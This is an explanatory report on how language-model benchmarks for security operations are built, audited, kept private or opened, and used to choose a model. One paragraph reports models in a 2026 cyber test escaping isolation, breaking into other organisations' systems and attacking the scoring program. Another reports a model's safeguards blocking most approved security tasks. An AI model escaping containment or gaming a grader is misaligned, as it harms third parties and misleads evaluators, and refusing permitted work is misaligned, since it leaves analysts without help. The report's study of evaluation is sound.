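Berriche and colleagues studied reliability (whether a test gives consistent results when only incidental details change) but not validity (whether it measures the ability it is supposed to measure). A test on CWE numbers could be marked perfectly and rank models the same way each time, and still be a poor measure of which ones can investigate a hijacked account. An unreliable test can't be valid, but fixing the stop rules and length limits won't make an exam resemble the work done in a SOC.

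Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues (2025), in *MEQA*, tried to assess both with a checklist for question-and-answer benchmarks. It has eight criteria, divided into 44 more specific ones that evaluators score from 1 to 5:

| Criterion | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Memorisation robustness | Does a good score require more than remembering training data? |
| Prompt robustness | Does the test try different wordings of the same question? |
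| Evaluation design | Does it score separate qualities separately, on a suitable scale? |
| Evaluator design | Do human or model judges have clear instructions and enough expertise? |
| Reproducibility | Can others get the code, prompts and data and run the test again? |
| Comparability | Do all models face the same conditions? |
| Validity | Do the tasks represent the real work? |
| Reliability | Does the test report its settings, repeat its runs and give margins of error? |

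Three people applied the checklist to nine security benchmarks. HarmBench-Cyber and WMDP-Cyber, which concern harmful uses of AI, got the highest average scores, 3.6 and 3.5. The question sets closer to defensive work scored lower, with 3.2 for SecEval, 2.9 for SEvenLLM, 2.8 for CyberMetric and 2.7 for SECURE. Most of the nine scored well on reproducibility and comparability but badly on prompt robustness and reliability.

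The later audit supports the low marks for reliability but suggests that the high marks for reproducibility are too generous. Raldua Veuthey and colleagues single out SecEval for its evaluation design, but its released code gets no answers from GPT-5.4 through the service that Berriche and colleagues used. A checklist can establish that the code exists, but finding out whether it works requires running it on a current model.

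A closed benchmark and an open one could also get the same average for opposite reasons, because a test gets high marks for memorisation robustness if its questions are private, but low marks for reproducibility if others can't obtain its data. Raldua Veuthey and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. They also had GPT-4o apply the checklist using written explanations of how well each benchmark met the criteria, and found that it gave higher scores when the explanation had a positive tone.

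### SentinelOne's criticisms

SentinelLABS has critiqued ExCyTIn-Bench, CyberSOCEval, CyberSecEval 3 and CTIBench, mainly on grounds of validity. Its parent company, SentinelOne, sells security products and competes with Microsoft and CrowdStrike, which helped make two of the four benchmarks. SentinelLABS also praises parts of the benchmarks, such as ExCyTIn-Bench's interactive logs and CyberSOCEval's careful statistics. The critique relies on early results, including those from the first version of ExCyTIn-Bench.

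SentinelLABS mainly objects that benchmarks treat security as a series of isolated questions, so the model never has to manage a queue of alerts or revise a theory as evidence arrives. The questions in ExCyTIn-Bench support this more strongly than SentinelLABS realised. Wu and colleagues list the shortest path to the answer for each of their 589 test questions. In 46 of them, the answer belongs to the alert that the question describes, and in another 413 it belongs to an alert that shares an account, file or other entity with the first. Only 130 questions, or 22%, need a longer path.

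Newer tests partly address the complaint. ALERT-BENCH, the test in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gives the agent only an alert to start from, and Simbian's hunting benchmark gives it no alert at all. SIABench still supplies questions, but later ones can depend on earlier answers. None of these tests includes a queue of unrelated alerts competing for attention or measures how long a team takes to contain an attack.

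SentinelLABS also wants tests that penalise wrong answers and in which "I don't know" is sometimes the best reply. SIABench gives zero marks both for giving up and for answering wrongly, although an analyst can take over when an agent gives up but may act on a confident wrong answer. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* reports that GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the benchmark's questions and answered 19.2% wrongly, while o3-mini gave up on 0.9% and answered 58.1% wrongly.

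The critique overstates the use of model judges when its summary says that all of today's benchmarks use language models to evaluate other models. A program marks the answers in CTIBench and CyberSOCEval, and Deason and colleagues used a model only to prepare the questions for CyberSOCEval. ALERT-BENCH and Simbian's benchmark can also do without a model judge, because the answer is a verdict or a list of timestamps.

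Judges seem to mark short answers accurately. Wu and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's marking of 163 ExCyTIn-Bench questions and found no mistakes, but the agent hadn't submitted an answer to 31 of them. Finding no mistakes in the other 132 is still consistent with an error rate of about 2% (3 ÷ 132). The marking rules are also lenient. If an agent names two accounts and one is right, the answer can count as correct.

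Berriche and colleagues tested whether a judge favours its own company's models. They had Sonnet 4.6 re-mark 437,508 answers that GPT-5.4 had already marked, including GPT-5.4's own. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of the answers, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher when it marked itself than when Sonnet marked it. Most of these answers were multiple choice, where a judge has little room for bias. On 120 deliberately difficult cases, people found that GPT-5.4 had marked seven wrongly. The criticism is stronger for longer answers, such as CTI-REALM's use of threat reports, where the judge's scores agreed only moderately with human ones.

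SentinelLABS's complaint about missing margins of error is still justified. The main results table in the 2026 version of ExCyTIn-Bench gives single averages. Even the margin of 0.04 that follows from the number of questions is too small, because it treats them as independent, and they concern only eight attacks. Statisticians correct for this by reducing the number of questions:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

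In this formula, n is the number of questions, k is the average number of questions per attack (about 74), and r is the correlation between results on questions about the same attack. Even if r is only 0.05, the 589 questions give about as much information as 127 independent ones, and the margin rises to almost 0.09. This margin is more relevant to a SOC, which wants to know how a model will handle an attack other than the eight in the benchmark.

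Some newer tests do better. Chakraborty and colleagues report standard errors for CTI-REALM, and Kassianik and colleagues ran every model three times on Splunk's competition questions. SIABench also repeats its runs three times, but only for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's results varied noticeably on the harder tasks, despite settings meant to make its output repeatable. SIABench has no repeated runs for the two leading models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are one point apart.

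The last criticism is that each test covers only one vendor's products, in tidy conditions. ExCyTIn-Bench uses one fictional company on Microsoft's cloud. Wu and colleagues reply that each of the eight attacks comes with different background activity, and that others could generate questions in the same way from Amazon or Google cloud logs, but they report results only for Microsoft's cloud.

Benchmarks now vary more. ALERT-BENCH runs on an open-source SIEM, and SIABench's evidence isn't tied to one vendor's products, so a team can check whether a model does well on more than one company's formats. No single test yet requires an agent to combine evidence from several clouds and an office network where some sensors don't work. SIABench explicitly assumes that all the evidence is intact and accessible, which isn't true when an attacker has erased the logs.

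## What closed benchmarks protect and what they cost

Berriche and colleagues were able to find wrong answer keys and broken scoring code in eight question sets because anyone can download at least part of each set. Outsiders can't check the tests that Sophos and GreyNoise run on their own data in the same way. Both companies have good reasons to keep that data private, but doing so prevents readers from comparing their results with anyone else's.

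### Why a comparison needs a shared test

Before concluding from two scores that one model is better, a reader has to rule out other explanations for the gap. One model may have had easier tasks, or a harness with better tools or more steps. If the scoring rules differed, the same answer may have earned credit for one model and lost marks for the other. Even when the tasks, harnesses and scoring rules match, the test's owner may have made a mistake, and outsiders can only find out by running the test again.

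CyberSOCEval shows why reruns matter. The Microsoft team could find the bug in the benchmark's code because Meta and CrowdStrike had released it as open source. In CrowdStrike's announcement (2025), a Meta director invited the AI and security communities to improve the benchmark. If it had been closed, the uncorrected scores would probably still stand.

Suppose two security companies each test one model on 200 of their own past incidents. Company A reports that model X solved 80% of them, and company B reports that model Y solved 68%. A buyer would probably choose X. These invented figures show the detail that neither company published:

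| | Company A, model X | Company B, model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen logins solved | 144 of 160 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Multi-stage attacks solved | 16 of 40 (40%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| Published score | 160 of 200 (80%) | 136 of 200 (68%) |

Model Y did better on both kinds of incident. Its overall score is lower only because most of company B's incidents were multi-stage attacks. Publishing the breakdown would help a little, but company A's stolen logins may have been easier to investigate than company B's, so readers still couldn't use the two tables to rank the models.

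Suppose both companies also run their models on a shared set of 60 stolen logins and 40 multi-stage attacks, with the same harness and scoring. At the same success rates, X would solve 54 + 16 = 70 incidents and Y would solve 57 + 20 = 77, which reverses their order. A gap of seven on 100 incidents could still be due to chance, but the companies can compare the models incident by incident and add more incidents if needed. They can also keep their private tests, since company A's own incidents are a better guide to how X will do with company A's customers.

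Older research on intrusion detection had the same problem. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes three careful studies that each ranked a different kind of algorithm first. One measured 99.9% accuracy for a conventional classifier and 98% for two types of neural network, while the other two studies favoured neural networks. Le attributes the contradiction more to differences in how the researchers ran their tests than to the algorithms.

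Academic researchers don't always share their materials either. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) reviewed 23 studies of models that assess software flaws and found that only seven had published their code, data or prompts.

### What companies protect by keeping data private

Incident records usually belong to a customer. They contain staff names, emails and internal addresses, and often evidence of a breach that the customer hasn't made public. Even with the names removed, an unusual combination of software, dates and locations can identify a company. Le cites an early study of why security research was so scarce. The study described companies' security as an unusually sensitive subject, and its main result was that its own attempt to test a theory with real data had failed.

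Published data can also help attackers. If GreyNoise released its labelled recordings, criminals could check which of their attacks it had recognised, and might work out which addresses belong to its sensors and avoid them. A SOC that published its own test would reveal its blind spots. This argument is much weaker for tests built from ATT&CK entries, CVE records or public reports, because attackers can already read those.

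Labelling incidents also takes a lot of analysts' time. If two analysts each spend an hour on each of 1,000 incidents, the work takes 2,000 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. A company that publishes the labelled incidents gives its competitors a free tool for improving their products. GreyNoise would also be giving away part of what it sells.

These are good reasons to withhold incidents and labels, but not to withhold the number of tasks, the mix of incidents, the scoring rule or the margins of error, which reveal little about any customer.

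### How answers reach a model

Owners also keep tests private to prevent contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide it into five kinds according to what would prevent it:

| Kind | What reaches the model | An example in cyber defence | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question or its answer, during training | Training data that includes CTIBench's questions | Keeping the test private or removing it from training data |
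| Derivative | The document behind the question, during training | A private question based on a public threat report | Checking where the material came from, or requiring several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome of an event, during training | A question about whether attackers will use a flaw, put to a model that has read about the attacks | Using events from after the model's training |
| Distributional | The pattern that such questions follow, during training | A new flaw whose description follows the same wording as thousands of others | Changing the details or generating new versions |
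| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | An agent that finds the ATT&CK page with the answer | Cutting off the network and reviewing what the agent did |

Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. Angulo and colleagues name cybersecurity as a field where derivative contamination is common, because experts have usually published the facts before anyone writes a question about them. Secrecy therefore adds little protection to a test based on public threat reports. It is much more effective when the test uses telemetry from unpublished incidents, so a private test built from Sophos's customer records is better protected than a private set of ATT&CK questions.

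A model's developer may see a test even if it is private. Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so the test's owner has to send the tasks there. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* raises the same concern about sending security advisories and code to a third party. Once the tasks have been sent, the test stays secret only if the developer doesn't store them or train on them.

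An agent may also search for the answers. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a test of cyber ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found that they were attacking the scoring program. The test ran with some safeguards deliberately relaxed, and one incident can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a test owner can't rely on isolation alone when the model under test is good at breaking into computers.

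### How much contamination raises scores

Evidence on whether leaked tasks inflate scores is mixed. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites an analysis of software-engineering benchmarks in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times higher on leaked tasks than on others. In *AICrypto* (2025), a test of cryptography skills, models tended to do worse on the 85 challenges whose official solutions were online than on the 65 without published solutions. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a leak, because the two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty.

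Evidence of contamination in defensive tests is also mixed. Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have memorised some answers to Splunk's competition questions, but CTIBench found little sign of memorised answers about software flaws. Contamination therefore seems to depend heavily on the benchmark and the model, so subtracting a fixed number of points cannot correct for it.

Developers can remove test material before training. *MiST* (2026), which describes how to train models for security work, excluded code changes that overlap with one benchmark and the CVE records that appear in two tasks from another, CTIBench. The full filtering process removed about 3.78% of the candidate training samples. But filters that look for matching text can miss reworded questions. Angulo and colleagues cite a study in which training on reworded test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level on those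 tests.

Readers rarely get enough information to judge the risk of contamination. Angulo and colleagues had two reviewers check 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports for details about it. Only 5% fully described their controls against direct contamination, and none covered all five kinds of contamination. The reviewers often disagreed about how to classify a document, so these figures are rough.

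### Why a secret test also ages

A test can become less useful even if its questions never leak. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 open models on 12 collections of dated questions, two of which extend CTIBench's severity and root-cause tasks to 116,711 and 132,103 items. It used each model's accuracy on one year's questions to predict its accuracy on a later year's, and the predictions got worse as the questions got older.

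Most benchmarks combine questions from several years into one score. Suppose a model scores 80%, 76%, 72% and 68% on questions from four successive years, and 65% on questions from the fifth. The average of the first four scores is 74%, which overestimates the fifth by nine points. The fourth year's score alone overestimates it by three. In the real data, Thomas and colleagues cut the average error by about a third by using only the latest year. This result covers all 12 collections, and the effect for the two security tasks may be larger or smaller.

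A company would learn little about stolen cloud session tokens from a secret test it wrote in 2020 about attacks on office servers, even if the answers never leaked. The sources behind an answer key can also disappear. *DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) could use only 2,338 of CTIBench's 2,500 knowledge questions because the team couldn't open the sources for the other 162. Only the owner of a closed test can find and replace its outdated questions, while outsiders can also do this for an open test.

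### What the research benchmarks release

Even a benchmark that researchers describe as public may be hard to rerun. Berriche and colleagues recorded how many questions each of the eight sets in their audit reports and releases, and which parts of the test work as released. The last column breaks down the 44 unclear settings in their audit by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Questions reported | Released | Scored in the audit | Parts that work as released | Unclear settings (of 9) |
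|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 100 | 100 | 100 | Prompts, running code, scoring code | 1 |
| CTIBench | 4,947 | 5,610 | 4,610 | Prompts, scoring code | 5 |
| AthenaBench | 8,100 | 8,100 | 8,100 | Prompts, running code, scoring code | 5 |
| CyberMetric | 10,000 | 10,180 | 500 | Prompts, running code, scoring code | 5 |
| SecEval | 2,126 | 2,189 | 2,189 | Prompts, running code, scoring code | 6 |
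| SECURE | 4,068 | 4,068 | 2,502 | Prompts | 6 |
| RedSage-Bench | 30,240 | 30,290 | 30,000 | Running code, scoring code | 8 |
| SecBench | 47,910 | 3,000 | 661 | None | 8 |

All eight benchmarks release answers with their questions, and none includes logs to search. Some of the differences in their sizes come from how they were counted. CyberMetric also has a separate set of 500 questions that people have checked, so the audit scored only those. A benchmark component can work as released but fail with a newer model, as the code that runs SecEval did with GPT-5.4.

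SecBench has by far the largest gap between the questions described and the questions published. *SecBench* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes 44,823 multiple-choice and 3,087 short-answer questions, most of them from a question-writing contest held in Chinese. The researchers, who include staff of the Chinese technology company Tencent, published 2,730 of the multiple-choice questions and 270 of the short-answer ones, according to their release page. Only 661 of the published multiple-choice questions are in English, and none of the short-answer ones are.

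SecBench's full set has nearly 9,000 multiple-choice questions in English, but outsiders can see only 661, or about one in 13. Those 661 make up 1.4% of the 47,910 questions in SecBench's description. A developer who reports an English score on the public version has therefore tested a model on a far smaller benchmark than the name suggests. Tencent's team could use the unpublished questions as a held-out test, but without a released prompt or scoring code, outsiders couldn't be sure that the public and private scores came from the same procedure.

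Tests of investigation also need to supply evidence. Access to it varies:

| Test | Tasks and answers | Logs or reports |
|---|---|---|
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Public | Public, from a simulated company |
| CyberSOCEval | Public | Public |
| Splunk's first competition | Public | Public |
| Simbian's hunting benchmark | On request | On request |
| CyberCertBench | On request, for qualified researchers | None needed |

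ExCyTIn-Bench and CyberSOCEval also come with open-source code. The audit by Berriche and colleagues doesn't cover licences, which can limit commercial use or training even when anyone can download the questions. A company should check a benchmark's licence before building on it.

Some commercial software licences also forbid customers from publishing performance tests without the vendor's consent, a restriction known as a DeWitt clause. Terms vary, so a SOC that tests a model inside a commercial SIEM should check its contract before publishing the scores.

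### Designs between open and closed

A test owner can release questions gradually. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes how LiveBench, a general benchmark, adds questions from recent news and research, keeps the newest ones private and publishes older sets. A security company could do the same with incidents, releasing each one after a few years if the customer agrees. Outsiders could then check the old answer keys and see how carefully the company labels its data. But somebody has to keep paying for new questions, and if the new ones are harder, a falling score may not mean that the models have got worse.

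Another approach is to separate the data by date. *HackerSignal* (2026), a benchmark for finding the CVE record that a piece of text refers to, uses flaws from before 2022 for training and flaws from 2024 onwards for testing. This keeps the answers out of the benchmark's own training data. A language model from 2026 may still have been trained on text about the 2024 flaws, so the dates need to move forward as new models are released, as they can in AthenaBench.

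Test makers can also alter the data to make familiar text harder for a model to recognise. *ThreatLens* (2026) describes a system that ranks software flaws by urgency. Its developers replace CVE numbers and exact dates with details such as the flaw's age. They can't fully reconstruct what the National Vulnerability Database contained on a past date, so some entries may include information that analysts added later. Simbian changes names and times for a similar reason. Even with these changes, a model may recognise an unusual attack from the sequence of events.

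Logs from simulated companies avoid the confidentiality problem. For example, Microsoft could publish the logs in ExCyTIn-Bench without exposing a customer. EvidenceForge, an open-source program from Cisco's threat-research group Talos, generates such logs. *Choose your fighter* (Bianco, 2026) used it to produce 80,054 records in 20 formats, covering six hours at an invented company. A test maker could publish the program and generate fresh logs for each new round of models.

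Simulated logs may not be realistic enough. They may lack the odd but harmless activity that causes false alarms, and a model that recognises a simulation may investigate differently from how it would in a real incident. Bianco asked models to rate how likely these logs were to be synthetic. One setting of GPT-5.6 Sol gave a typical rating of 96 out of 100, though most settings gave much lower ratings.

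An independent host could run models on private incidents from several companies. The companies would have to trust the host with their data, but they wouldn't have to show it to competitors. A host can also publish more detailed results for tests that are already public. Stanford AIMS Lab, for example, shows how five models did on each of 5,483 CTIBench questions. Readers can use these results to compare two models question by question, or to check the answer key for questions that every model got wrong.

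A shared harness would help even if the data stayed private. Berriche and colleagues released theirs as a free program, Sayf-Eval, which can test models running on a developer's servers or on the user's own machine. It can publish total scores and settings while withholding the questions. If two companies used it on their own incidents, they would have the same harness and scoring, but their results would still have the problem in the example of models X and Y. They would also need a few tasks in common.

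For incident investigation, the most promising compromise is a simulated company with a public log generator, a shared harness and a small private test set for each new round. This design protects customers and lets outsiders check the older rounds. Its main weakness is that simulated incidents may differ from real ones, which companies could test by checking whether models rank in the same order on both.

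### DefenderBench as a general open suite

Zhang and colleagues, at Microsoft and the University of British Columbia, built DefenderBench as an affordable toolkit that covers attack, defence and security knowledge. It downloads public datasets, gives every model the same simple agent, and lets users add their own models and tasks.

The suite has eight tests. In two of them, the model tries to take over a simulated network. In the others, it identifies malicious messages, identifies malicious web pages, answers CTIBench knowledge questions, looks for flaws in two collections of code, and repairs vulnerable code. The overall score is the plain average of all eight. The last two columns below come from averaging the published results for the attack tests and the other six separately:

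| Model | Overall score | Two attack tests | Other six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.7 | 100.0 | 75.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.0 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.8 | 66.7 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 69.5 | 56.3 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.0 | 20.8 | 70.4 |
| Simple program without a language model | 43.8 | 20.8 | 51.5 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 12 points overall, but by less than two points on the six tests that don't involve attacking a network. A security team that chose a model by its DefenderBench score would mostly be selecting for skill at attacking networks. All these models are several generations old.

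The code-repair score measures how closely a model's code resembles the official repair. That repair usually changes only a few lines of the vulnerable code, so a program that returns the code untouched scores 83.2, more than any of the models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not reflect the quality of a repair but still include it in the average.

Some of the printed totals also appear to be wrong. The table lists 50.8 for OpenAI's o4-mini, whose eight results average 59.4, and the totals for o1-preview and o1-mini are almost five points too high. Readers can find these errors because the researchers published the result of each test. If a company published only a total, nobody outside the company could notice such a mistake.

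DefenderBench shows that an open suite can be cheap to run and easy to extend. Most of its tests use only 500 examples. But it has no SIEM alerts to triage or incidents to investigate, so it doesn't cover the main work of a SOC. Cisco's newer Sec-ACE comes closer to covering that work, and its separate scores for attack and defence are more useful to a buyer than a single average.

### How Cisco Talos suggests choosing a model

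A public suite can't reproduce a particular SOC's telemetry, prompts and tools. Bianco therefore recommends that each SOC run its own small test, and demonstrated how with the EvidenceForge logs. The demonstration covered Anthropic and OpenAI models in 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort. Each model searched the logs with ordinary command-line tools and rated them from 0 (real) to 100 (synthetic). The logs were synthetic, so a higher rating was more accurate.

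For each combination, Bianco ran five rounds of four prompts, which told the model to act as a threat hunter, a detection engineer, a network analyst or a specialist in computers' own logs. Each round's score was the average of its four ratings, and the final score was the median of the five rounds. Bianco also measured cost, time and how far the worst round fell below the median. If five rounds scored 90, 88, 91, 89 and 40, the median would be 89 and the worst round would be 49 points below it, a gap that an average alone would not show.

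The selection has two stages. The first removes any setting that another setting beats or equals on every measure. The settings that remain form what economists call a Pareto frontier, where improving on one measure means giving up something on another. The SOC then sets limits for what it can accept. These figures are invented:

| Setting | Score | Cost | Minutes | Worst round below median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
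| A | 92 | $9.00 | 30 | 4 |
| B | 90 | $12.00 | 35 | 6 |
| C | 84 | $2.00 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 86 | $1.50 | 6 | 30 |

Setting A is better than B on every measure, so there is no reason to choose B. If the SOC can spend at most $5 and won't accept a round more than 10 points below the median, it should choose C. Another SOC with a larger budget and more time might choose A.

More reasoning usually raised the cost but didn't reliably improve the scores. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8 points when Bianco raised its reasoning effort from medium to high, then lost 9.5 at the next level. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell with every increase. At the highest setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned 15 of its 29 answers in an invalid format. Claude Fable was unusable for this task because its safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts, even though Anthropic had approved the account for security work. Bianco counted the cost and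 time of failed attempts, which a comparison of only successful answers would have left out.

The scores are a poor guide to which model investigates best. Every combination received the same synthetic logs and no real ones for comparison, so a model that suspected all logs of being fake would have scored close to 100 without examining anything. The effect of the prompts may also partly reflect how suspicious each role made the model. However, the selection method doesn't depend on this task, so a SOC can use it with better cases.

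Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* also warns against choosing a model from general leaderboards alone. It recommends running representative cases several times with the prompts and tools that analysts will use, recording how many answers are usable, and repeating the test as models and prices change. For triage, those cases should include many harmless alerts, since the demonstration can't show how often a model would raise a false alarm.

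Such a test would cost about $330 to run on 50 cases, with each case run five times under each of four settings. This assumes a third of a dollar per question, roughly what the best models cost in the Splunk experiment. Getting experienced analysts to agree on the right answers would probably cost far more.
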